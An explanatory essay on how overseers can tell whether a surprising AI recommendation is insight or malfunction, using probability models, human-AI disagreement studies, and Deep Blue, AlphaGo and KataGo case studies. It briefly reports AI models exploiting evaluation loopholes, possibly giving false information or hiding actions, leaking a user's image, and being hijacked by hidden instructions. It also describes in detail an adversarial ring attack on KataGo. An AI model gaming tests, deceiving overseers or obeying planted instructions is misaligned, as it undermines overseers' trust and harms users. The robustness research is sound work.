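# Deciding whether a surprising AI recommendation reflects insight or malfunction

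## What a surprising recommendation is and how to weigh it

AI systems now advise people on diagnoses, loans, bail and moves in board games, and increasingly they advise other AI systems. Their advice is usually close to what the recipient would have done anyway, but sometimes it is surprising, like the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, which expert commentators at first thought was a mistake. The recipient of such advice has to judge whether the system has found something they missed or has gone wrong, usually before anyone knows the outcome.

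The overseer is the person or model that can accept, reject or check a recommendation before it takes effect. A recommendation is surprising if the overseer, knowing the situation, judged it unlikely to be right. It is an insight if it is better than the overseer's own choice for reasons the overseer had not seen, and a malfunction if it is worse, whether because of a bug, bad data, an unfamiliar input, a flaw from training or the pursuit of a wrong goal. Deference means adopting the recommendation against one's own judgement, and an override means rejecting or changing it. A deference policy is a written or learned rule for when to accept, reject or check recommendations. People err in both directions. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, while algorithm aversion is preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Algorithm appreciation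 is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.

### Surprise depends on the overseer

A recommendation is surprising when it differs from what a particular overseer already believes, so surprise is evidence about both the recommendation and the overseer's beliefs. Someone who has never played Go would find AlphaGo's move 37 no stranger than any other move.

In a simple model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that a system is reliable and gives some claim a 5% chance of being true. If the system then asserts the claim, Bayes' rule raises belief in the claim from 5% to 50% and lowers confidence in the system from 90% to 47%. People seem to reason roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested the model in *The Bi-directional Relationship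 between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Their participants read, for instance, that a nurse or a drug addict recommended Valium for a severe cough, and unexpected claims lowered the perceived reliability of whoever made them.

The update is only as reliable as the 5% estimate it uses. If an overseer finds a correct claim implausible because they know less than the system does, they will wrongly lower their assessment of the system.

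### How recommendations go wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists documented failures of general-purpose AI. Systems have invented legal precedents, failed at basic calculation and causal reasoning, and misclassified images when the lighting or background changed. AI agents, which act as well as advise, have misused tools, and groups of agents have failed to coordinate. One agent sent a user's private image to a third party. Attackers can also cause failures by hiding instructions in a website or database that an agent reads.

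Most of these are blunders, which often look odd or prove unsound when inspected. But a system pursuing a wrong goal could give bad advice that is competent and well argued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that exploit loopholes in their evaluations, and warns that a system whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions might give false information or conceal what it does. Probabilities that treat errors as accidents will then overstate the chance that the advice is good, because the faulty advice may be the kind that the overseer fails to catch.

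### Who is right when the two disagree

Take a yes-or-no question. The AI answers correctly with probability a and the overseer with probability h. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other made a mistake on the same case. They can then disagree in just two ways. Either the AI is right and the overseer wrong, which has probability a(1−h), or the overseer is right and the AI wrong, which has probability h(1−a). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) builds its model of advice-taking from the same terms. Given a disagreement, the chance that the AI is right is

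p = a(1−h) / [a(1−h) + h(1−a)]

Knowing that an AI is right 95% of the time is of little use to an overseer who disagrees with it unless they also know how accurate they are themselves. If the overseer is right 80% of the time, the AI is right in 83% of their disagreements. If the overseer is also right 95% of the time, the AI is right in half of them, and if the overseer is right 99% of the time, the AI is right in only 16%.

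The same result is easier to remember as odds. Dividing the AI's odds of being right (19 to 1) by the overseer's (4 to 1) gives 4.75 to 1. This is the two-judge case of a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts that the best way to combine the votes of independent judges of known accuracy is to weight each vote by the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right.

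There is a philosophical case for the formula's use of track records alone. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first would beg the question by saying "the answer is $43, so my friend must have slipped". Christensen's principle of Independence forbids relying on the disputed reasoning to decide how much a dissenter's opinion should count. Thomas Kelly objects that this throws away evidence, since one friend may have reasoned well and the other badly. Christensen replies that the original evidence still bears on what each should believe, and that the principle covers only the extra evidence that the disagreement supplies.

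The formula is exact only if one of the two answers must be right. Both friends could be wrong about the bill, and an AI and an overseer who favour different treatments or Go moves could both be wrong too. When there are more than two possible answers, the AI's chance of being right is lower than p, and the overseer's is lower than 1−p.

### What shared errors change

Real errors are seldom independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. One fact survives any amount of overlap. Cases where both are right or both are wrong count equally towards each party's accuracy, so the AI's lead in accuracy, a−h, comes entirely from the disagreements. If d is the share of cases on which the two disagree, it follows that

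p = 1/2 + (a−h) / 2d

Shared errors make d smaller, which moves p further from one half, in favour of whichever party has the better record. Suppose the 95% AI is wrong only on cases where the 80% overseer is also wrong. They then disagree on 15% of cases, and the AI is right in all of them. But shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When errors are independent, 1.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 5.9% when the overseer shares every AI error.

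*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects counts from seven clinical studies that can be used to test this. In one study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions before and after seeing the output of a real AI tool. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time unaided, and the tool was right 73% of the time. The formula for independent errors predicts that the tool would be right in 45% of disagreements, and it was right in slightly less than that, 42%. Both were wrong in 13% of cases, while independence implies 6%. In another study, of heart traces with a simulated AI, the AI was more accurate than the humans (70% against 59%) and was right in 68% of disagreements, more than the predicted 62%.

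The formula holds up fairly well even with a lot of overlap. Its bigger weakness is that it treats all disagreements alike. The endoscopists ended up on the right side of 69% of their disagreements, compared with 58% if they had always kept their first answer, so something about the individual cases must have helped them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests what that could be. On one set of threat-detection problems, the people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, and the AI caught technical threats, such as disguised links, that the people missed. The samples were small, but an overseer who knew of that pattern would do better to consider the kind of threat than to apply any overall p.

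Stated confidence alone does not show how much weight a surprising recommendation deserves. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study agents whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases to which an agent gives 70% turn out true. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will do worse than the least accurate agent in some settings, unless it essentially always follows the same agent. This is because a "95%" that is calibrated over all cases need not be calibrated over the cases where the other party disagrees. Complete certainty is the exception, so one party can decide while the other overrides only obvious errors. Peng and colleagues argue that doing better than that requires either independence or data on how the two parties' answers and the truth vary together.

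Overlap in evidence also affects how strongly an overseer should believe a conclusion after hearing the AI. If both have read the same test result, the overseer should count it only once. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who counts shared evidence twice and fully trusts the AI. In this model, a more capable AI can make the worker less accurate once the worker already holds more than half of the AI's evidence. The harm comes from ignoring the correlation, since extra information never makes an ideal Bayesian worse off (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). In practice, people may err more by giving the AI too little weight. When Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 workers answering multiple-choice questions with AI help, they found that the workers gave the AI about a quarter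 of the weight it deserved.

### Why a good record is not enough

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects AI preemptionism, the view that you should replace your judgement with the output of a system that outperforms you. The argument for this view is that if the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make the result worse. An invented example with round numbers shows where this argument fails.

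Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, and 1% of them come from a malfunction. Half of those 100 faulty recommendations look outlandish to the overseer. So do 0.5% of the 9,900 sound ones, because the system sometimes uses information the overseer doesn't have. That makes 50 outlandish recommendations that are faulty and about 50 that are sound. So only about half of the outlandish recommendations are sound, even though 99% of all the system's recommendations are.

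The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the recommendation is sound than if it is faulty. A sound recommendation looks outlandish 0.5% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time, so the ratio for an outlandish recommendation is 1/100. The system's record gives odds of 99 to 1 that a recommendation is sound, and multiplying those odds by 1/100 makes them almost exactly even.

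The result depends heavily on how often sound advice looks outlandish, which hardly anyone measures. If the rate is 2% instead of 0.5%, an outlandish recommendation is sound 80% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, it is sound 17% of the time. The rate will probably rise as systems become more capable than their overseers. If it does, and malfunctions do not become more common too, accepting strange advice will more often be the right response. An overseer who learned their habits on a weaker system will probably override a stronger one too often.

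*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that research on trust mostly explains how people come to trust a system, not how to tell whether a specific recommendation deserves reliance. Lange proposes that users defer to a proven system by default but withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Each of these is a reason to think that the system's overall record does not apply to the case at hand. Lange's list does not include strangeness alone, but the example suggests that it should, at least when sound advice seldom looks strange.

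### How sure is sure enough

Whether to act on p depends on the stakes. Let G be what the overseer gains by accepting the recommendation if it is sound, and L what they lose by accepting it if it is faulty, both measured against going their own way. Accepting pays if pG is greater than (1−p)L, which means if

p > L / (G + L)

If following a faulty recommendation does nine times as much harm as following a sound one does good, the threshold for accepting is 0.9. In the example of the 95% accurate AI and the 80% accurate overseer, p was 0.83, so the overseer should not simply accept the recommendation, even though the AI is much more likely to be right. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the overseer should accept the recommendation.

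Medicine has used this reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its harms. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed estimates of this threshold for tuberculosis in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. Calculations put it at 2–3%, while clinicians put their own at 20–50%. One explanation is that clinicians count harm they inflict as worse than harm they allow. It is unclear whether that is a mistake or a value that the calculations leave out. An overseer may well feel the same way about harm from strange advice they approved.

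### What a check is worth

An overseer who is unsure can look for more evidence. Suppose 90% of sound recommendations pass a certain check, and 20% of faulty ones do. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so it raises the probability that a recommendation is sound from 0.50 to 0.82. A second, independent pass raises it to 0.95. Failing the first check would have lowered it from 0.50 to 0.11.

A check has value only if its result could change the decision. With the threshold at 0.9, a single check of this quality can do that only when the probability before the check is between about 0.67 and 0.99. Below that range, the recommendation stays under the threshold even if it passes, and above it, the recommendation stays over the threshold even if it fails. The table gives the expected gains when L is nine times G, before subtracting the cost of the check.

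| Chance the advice is sound | Best choice without a check | Accept only if it passes one check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | reject: 0 | −0.45G | nothing |
| 0.80 | reject: 0 | 0.36G | 0.36G |
| 0.90 | either: 0 | 0.63G | 0.63G |
| 0.95 | accept: 0.50G | 0.77G | 0.27G |
| 0.995 | accept: 0.95G | 0.89G | nothing |

The check is worth most at the threshold. For the outlandish recommendation at 0.50, a single check isn't worth paying for, but two can be. Accepting only after two independent passes yields an average of 0.225G before the cost of checking. The overseer runs the second check only if the first passes, which happens 55% of the time, so this approach is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 0.145G.

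All of this depends on the second check being independent, and the easiest one, asking another AI model, often is not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The tendency was stronger among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found correlated errors in newer models too, when GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer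 than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

If the checks' errors in the example have a correlation of 0.56, a faulty recommendation that gets past the first check also gets past the second 65% of the time, instead of 20%. Passing both checks then raises the probability that the outlandish recommendation is sound from 0.50 to only 0.87. That is below the threshold, so the two checks don't justify acting on it at these stakes.

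Switching to another company's model helps little, since Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. Small open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the frontier models (a correlation of 0.07), but they were wrong much more often. A majority vote among eleven models of both kinds reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for just the three frontier models from different companies.

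## Three puzzling moves by Deep Blue in 1997

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built to beat him. He had won their first match 4–2 the year before and won the first game of the rematch, but he lost the rematch 3½–2½. People still argue about three things Deep Blue did in the first two games. The first was a terrible move that may have looked brilliant. The second was a pair of strong moves that Kasparov thought no computer could have found. The third was a mistake that he failed to notice, perhaps because he had stopped expecting Deep Blue to make any.

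Like a person overseeing an AI, Kasparov had to judge Deep Blue's strange moves without seeing the calculations behind them. But he was its opponent, so unlike an overseer, he couldn't reject its moves.

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It tried possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scored the resulting positions, and repeated the process one step deeper for as long as time allowed. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that it searched 100–200 million positions per second. It usually searched six to eight pairs of moves ahead, and in some positions 20 or more. Chess programmers call the limit of such a search its horizon, and the program does not evaluate anything beyond it.

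### Game 1: the rook move

By the 44th move of game 1, Kasparov was winning. He had two pawns side by side, two steps from the far edge of the board, where a pawn turns into a queen. Deep Blue, playing Black, could have delayed him by moving a rook to the square f5 (44...Rf5), which attacks the white king and forces White to respond. Instead, it moved the rook to d1 (44...Rd1), at White's end of the board, where it neither attacked the king nor got in the way of the pawns. Kasparov advanced a pawn, and Deep Blue's side resigned.

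Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, explains the move in his memoir *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). According to Hsu, the program intended to play 44...Rf5, but a bug in how it handled its time limits made it play the losing move instead. The team had seen the bug before, when it made a smaller version of the machine give up a pawn for nothing in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. The programmer Joseph Hoane finally fixed it on the night after game 1. Hyatt and others discuss these passages of the memoir in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*

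Finley (2012) reported in *Accidental victory?* that Deep Blue could not select a move and picked one at random, which is what Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Campbell told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been working out how to prolong the game and switched to a different move at the last second. The accounts differ on whether it had already found a good move, but in both it played Rd1 without reasoning.

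One possible explanation for a weak-looking move is that every move loses, and a program that has calculated far enough might have no reason to prefer the one that looks toughest. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarises Nate Silver's account, in which Kasparov concluded that Deep Blue had foreseen a checkmate 20 or more moves away. This wasn't absurd, since the machine sometimes searched that deep. The grandmaster John Nunn analysed the better move, 44...Rf5, in 1997 notes reprinted in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014). His main line runs for another 14 moves, with White making a new queen while the black rooks keep attacking the king. So 44...Rf5 probably lost too, only more slowly. The theory doesn't explain why a program that was trying to prolong the game would choose the quicker loss.

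Nate Silver's larger claim is that the move, Rd1, shook Kasparov's confidence and so helped decide the match. Campbell gave this some support, telling Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. But he offered the effect on Kasparov's confidence and the match as a theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. In his book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov writes that he dismissed Rd1 as the kind of inexplicable move that computers make when they are lost. Hyatt, a chess programmer, at first doubted that the bug had happened. He accepted it after checking Hsu's book, but still considered its effect on Kasparov speculation.

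Kasparov had an obvious interest in denying that a bug had fooled him, but his behaviour fits his denial better than it fits the bug story. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes him as exuberant after game 1, in which the machine had played just as he expected. In game 2 he set a trap that relied on Deep Blue being short-sighted, which would be an odd plan against a machine he believed could see 20 moves ahead.

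### Game 2: the pawns it didn't take

The trap offered Deep Blue, now playing White, two pawns. At move 36 it could win them by sending its queen deep into Kasparov's position with 36.Qb6. Kasparov could then push a pawn to e4, freeing his cramped queen and bishop. Grandmasters in the audience predicted 36.Qb6, according to The Independent, and Nunn noted that most chess programs of the time took the pawns.

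Deep Blue first traded a pair of pawns with 36.axb5, which opened a path for its rooks along the edge of the board. Then it played 37.Be4, putting its bishop on the square Kasparov's pawn needed. Kasparov had no active plan left, and Deep Blue's queen and rook slowly broke into his position.

Kasparov knew that these were good moves but doubted that a computer had chosen them, and after game 3 he suggested that humans might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He had some grounds for suspicion. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich describe in *A new era* how his team compared the first two games on the night of game 2. In game 1 the machine had played like any other computer, grabbing material and missing long-term weaknesses. In game 2, a day later, it played with a strategic skill that few grandmasters had, and its thinking times became irregular.

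Hyatt reproduces the machine's log for move 37, which supports a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue initially preferred Qb6, scoring it at 53 and 55 at search depths 9 and 10, where higher numbers are better for White. At depth 11 the score for Qb6 fell to 32, Be4 scored 37, and the program switched. It played Be4 after a little over three minutes. Hyatt's own program, Crafty, made the same reversal when he ran it on the position. It valued Qb6 at 1.13 pawns until a deeper search cut that to 0.51, and then it preferred Be4 at 0.70. A program that calculated far enough would find the problem with Qb6 by ordinary search, without any humanlike sense of danger, whereas Kasparov had assumed that the move simply won a pawn and that any computer would play it.

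The log also shows errors in people's recollections. Schaeffer and Plaat, who know computer chess well, wrote that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on Be4. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich wrote that the 15-minute wait came before move 35.

Deep Blue's choice of 36.axb5 took longer to explain. In *Deep Blue -- Part II*, Price (1998) reports asking Hsu about the move after a talk. Hsu said the program had been examining both axb5 and Qb6, and that axb5 reached the top of its list only when the program rejected Qb6 at the last minute. He didn't know why it rejected Qb6. The log was too basic to record what all the chess chips were doing, and the rules had barred him from using the terminal during play to find out.

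Later programs also failed to reproduce the choice at first. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, ran Fritz 9 on the position for 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 for 47. Each examined at least as many positions as Deep Blue would have in the seven minutes it seems to have spent on the move. Both still ranked Qb6 first, though its score kept falling, in Shredder's case from 1.39 to 0.52. Mader found this odd, given how much chess software had improved since 1997.

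By 2015 the leading programs Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6 all chose Deep Blue's move, 36.axb5, as Albert Silver (2015) reports in *Deep Blue's cheating move*. Komodo's published analysis took just over two minutes. The move was excellent, but Komodo also found that 36.Qb6 would have been strong if White had followed it with Be4 instead of taking pawns.

There is no good evidence that anyone interfered, though none of this strictly proves that nobody did. The psychologist Christopher Chabris, who was in the control room for the whole match, reports in *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002) that there was no human intervention. In 2016 Kasparov took back his conclusions about the game, according to Chess.com's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*.

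### Game 2: the resignation

Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, when its rook was attacking his queen and he was about to lose his bishop. That night chess players on the internet found that he could have drawn the game by perpetual check. He needed to move his queen to e3, close to the white king, let White take the bishop, and then attack the king again and again so that it could never escape. This was possible only because Deep Blue's previous move, 44.Kf1, had left its king exposed. Nunn recommends moving the king into the corner with 44.Kh1 instead.

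Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine, to tell him that he could have drawn the game he resigned. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he thought for five minutes and admitted that he had missed the draw. He later said he had never resigned a drawn position before.

Greengard's explanation is that Kasparov trusted the machine too much. Against a human, he would have tried his luck in case his opponent had slipped, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Campbell's theory is much the same. On this view, Kasparov took the fact that Deep Blue had entered the position as evidence that it contained no draw. That was reasonable for short tactics, which the machine almost never missed. But the draw lay slightly beyond its search horizon, so entering the position was no evidence against a draw.

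Trust can't be the whole explanation, because the draw was very hard to find. A contributor to the TalkChess forum thread *Deep Blue* recalls that several people spent all night using every computer they had to convince everyone else of it. Kasparov had also been losing ground throughout the game, and a tired, demoralised player might have resigned that position against anyone. Trust probably stopped him from looking for the draw, which was so deep that it would have been hard to find even if he had looked.

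Kasparov was still wrong to stop looking. Resigning scored zero, and playing on could not have scored less. It would have taken only some time and energy, so even a small chance that the machine had erred was worth testing.

Deep Blue played Be4 because its search reached far enough to find what was wrong with Qb6, but it missed the draw because the search stopped a few moves short of the perpetual check. Kasparov could not understand how the same machine could do both, and he took the contrast as a sign of human help.

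### What could have settled it at the time

The machine's log would have been the best evidence on the rook move. If it had shown that the program chose 44...Rf5 just before playing 44...Rd1, nobody would have needed to explain the move by supposing that the program saw checkmate 20 moves ahead. The log would also have largely explained Be4. It would have helped less with the final position, because a log can show that a program played a different move from the one it calculated, but not what the calculation missed. At most, readers could have used the search depth to decide where to start looking for errors.

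A log also has to be trustworthy, and this one belonged to IBM, the party Kasparov suspected. During the match IBM agreed to print the logs and seal them, but Mader says it published them only about three years after dismantling the machine. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who helped train Deep Blue, says he got copies in 1997. A reader commenting on Albert Silver's article objected that IBM could have altered the logs before printing them, which is hard to rule out when a document appears years later. That objection would have been much harder to make if a neutral party had received a copy after each game, or if observers had watched the output live, as *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* suggests.

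Rerunning the search would have tested more directly whether Deep Blue could find Be4 by itself. A single failure would have meant little, because hundreds of chips shared the work and, as Hyatt points out in the discussion under Price's report, parallel searches don't always give the same result twice. The test would have needed several runs with the same settings and time limits. These might also have exposed the bug, since a random move is unlikely to keep recurring. But a rerun with the same time limit could easily have repeated the king blunder, because the program's only fault there was that it stopped too soon.

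Kasparov's team checked positions from game 2 on their own computers that night. For 36.axb5, the check was misleading. The programs of 1997 favored winning the pawns, so their disagreement made the move look less like a computer's. Mader's test shows that much stronger programs could still mislead people nine years later. A weaker engine can't reliably judge a move whose merit lies beyond what it can search. Using a second engine worked much better for the final position, because once someone had suggested the queen move, people could use ordinary programs to test White's replies one at a time.

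Knowledge of earlier bugs would have helped most with the rook move. The Deep Blue team knew that the program had thrown away a pawn at random about a month earlier. Kasparov apparently did not, though IBM could easily have told him. When a program known to play random moves makes one that loses at once, the move is far more likely to be a malfunction than a deep idea. The same knowledge would have done little to explain Be4, since a random move is rarely that good. It might have helped Kasparov in the final position, even though a different weakness caused the mistake there, because he would have had a recent reason to think that Deep Blue could blunder.

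## Strange moves by Go programs: AlphaGo and KataGo

Programmers wrote most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned its play from examples, which made its odd moves harder to trace to a cause. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won 4–1. AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 looked like a mistake but was good. Its move 79 in game 4 was a mistake, and AlphaGo lost the game because of it. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one of the developers said that the same version would play the whole match. The two moves are therefore close to a controlled comparison, since the same program made them against the same opponent three days apart.

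In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between expert humans, so its policy network estimated how likely a strong human was to play each possible move. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* explains that the policy network reduced the number of moves the search had to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead it had to look.

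*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides the search into four steps, which AlphaGo repeated many times before each move. It followed promising moves to the edge of what it had already explored, and added a new position there. It then judged that position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and used the answer to update its estimates for the moves that led there. To decide which move to follow at each point, it picked the one with the highest value of

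Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. A move that humans rarely play has a tiny P, so the search tries it only after trying more popular moves many times. If the move then turns out well, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it.

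### Move 37: a good move that looked bad

Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above it, on the fifth. Players usually make this move, called a shoulder hit, closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it gives the opponent a lot of territory. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, put the stone on his display board and then moved it because he thought the move had been relayed incorrectly. David Silver, AlphaGo's main programmer, told MIT Technology Review that the move surprised the program's makers too. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 and then advised the team, was also puzzled at first, but said that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the others on the board.

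AlphaGo had little track record for anyone to judge it by. It had beaten Fan in October and Lee the day before. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, told Nina Haikara that before the match the team hadn't known how strong the program was against a player of Lee's level.

After the match, Google, which owns DeepMind, said that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This figure came from the policy network and measures how unusual the move was compared with the human games AlphaGo had learned from, not how good it was. The value network and the search estimated the move's quality and AlphaGo's chance of winning. They must have rated the move highly, or AlphaGo wouldn't have played it.

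Go programs have since become much stronger, so we can use them to judge the move. David Wu, the main developer of the open-source program KataGo, says that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. This is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure, but the ratio doesn't measure how much better the move is than people thought in 2016, because AlphaGo's figure was a prediction of what humans would play, whereas KataGo's network learned to predict what KataGo's own search would choose. A move that was very unusual for a human in 2016 is fairly ordinary for a modern program.

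Wu also says that KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes around move 37, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves that were about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one exchange of moves first and then the same shoulder hit. By contrast, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But a stone can turn out to be useful even if another move would have worked just as well. KataGo learned Go by methods that DeepMind pioneered, so any bias it has is probably towards AlphaGo's style, which makes its lukewarm evaluation of the move more convincing.

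Move 37 was therefore a small insight. The commentators were wrong to think it was a mistake, but an overseer could have replaced it with a normal move and lost almost nothing.

### Move 79: a mistake with a 70% chance of winning

*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4. Lee then played move 78, wedging a white stone into AlphaGo's position in the centre. Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2. AlphaGo replied badly and eventually resigned.

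Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but "thought" it was doing well until move 87. NPR (2016) quotes his clarification that by "thought" he just meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and dived at move 87. The problem is that this estimate stayed high for several moves after the mistake. Losing one game from 70% doesn't by itself show that the estimate was wrong.

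According to *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, a news report on the game, commentators also wondered whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would work out later. After the previous three games, the question was reasonable. Irpan (2016) explained at the time why AlphaGo's good moves could look bad. The program maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would give up points if that made the win safer. However, a program that has misjudged the position may also give up points.

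*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond analysed the game and concluded the next day that Lee's brilliant-looking move 78 didn't actually work. Some commentators found the correct reply during the game. But asking another program might not have helped. In 2018 an amateur tried the position on Leela Zero, an open-source program that learned in much the same way as DeepMind's. Even after simulating a million continuations, the program chose AlphaGo's losing reply.

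DeepMind's Aja Huang offered two possible causes in a talk that June, according to notes in the thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, which was also Deep Blue's problem with the perpetual check, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. By then the latest version played the position correctly, apparently because DeepMind had trained it more, but that doesn't show which explanation was right.

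The team already knew that AlphaGo had weaknesses of this kind. Steve Hsu (2020) summarises an interview in which David Silver said that holes in AlphaGo's play showed up in about one game in five, and that he had predicted it might lose a game to Lee this way. At that rate, a five-game match has a 67% chance of containing at least one such game, if games are independent. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM recalls that Silver called these persistent errors of evaluation "delusions". After game 4, Silver told reporters that a program that learns for itself may have holes in its knowledge, and that it takes strong players to expose them (The Korea Times, 2017).

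At move 58 of game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee kill a group of its stones, and Fan wondered whether it had blundered again. When he studied the data, he found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed, and concluded that it wasn't confused the way it had been in game 4. In *Challenge Match*, Fan calls the exchange foolish if the aim is to find the best move, but says that AlphaGo was by no means behind. The dead stones later helped AlphaGo elsewhere on the board, and it won the game.

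Fan's conclusion seems right, but AlphaGo's steady estimate at move 58 was weak evidence for it, because the estimate had been just as steady after the blunder in game 4. Better evidence came over the next 30 moves, as Lee played on and the estimate rose above 70% and then to 84% instead of collapsing.

### How amateurs' tactics beat KataGo

More training fixed the position from game 4, and later programs became far stronger than AlphaGo had been in 2016. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that weaknesses remained. They trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see what moves KataGo's network would suggest in any position, but not the network's weights. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

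In the attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but its network misjudges the danger and it plays elsewhere. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

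Wang and colleagues tested two versions of KataGo, the ordinary one and a defended one that couldn't pass until passing was safe. They added the defense because an earlier attack had won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon. It stopped that attack but not the ring, or "cyclic", attack. Search is measured in visits, the number of times the program goes through its search tree before moving. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the defended one.

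With more search, the ordinary version lost less often, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 82% of games when the ordinary version used a million visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. There were only 50 games at each setting, so the gap between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97% is too large to be chance.

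The attacker isn't good at Go and loses to amateurs, who don't fall for its trick. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the same method against several other leading programs.

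### Why three defences failed

People can recognise the trap and explain it to a beginner, so it should be easy to teach a superhuman program to avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of doing so, then trained new attackers against each.

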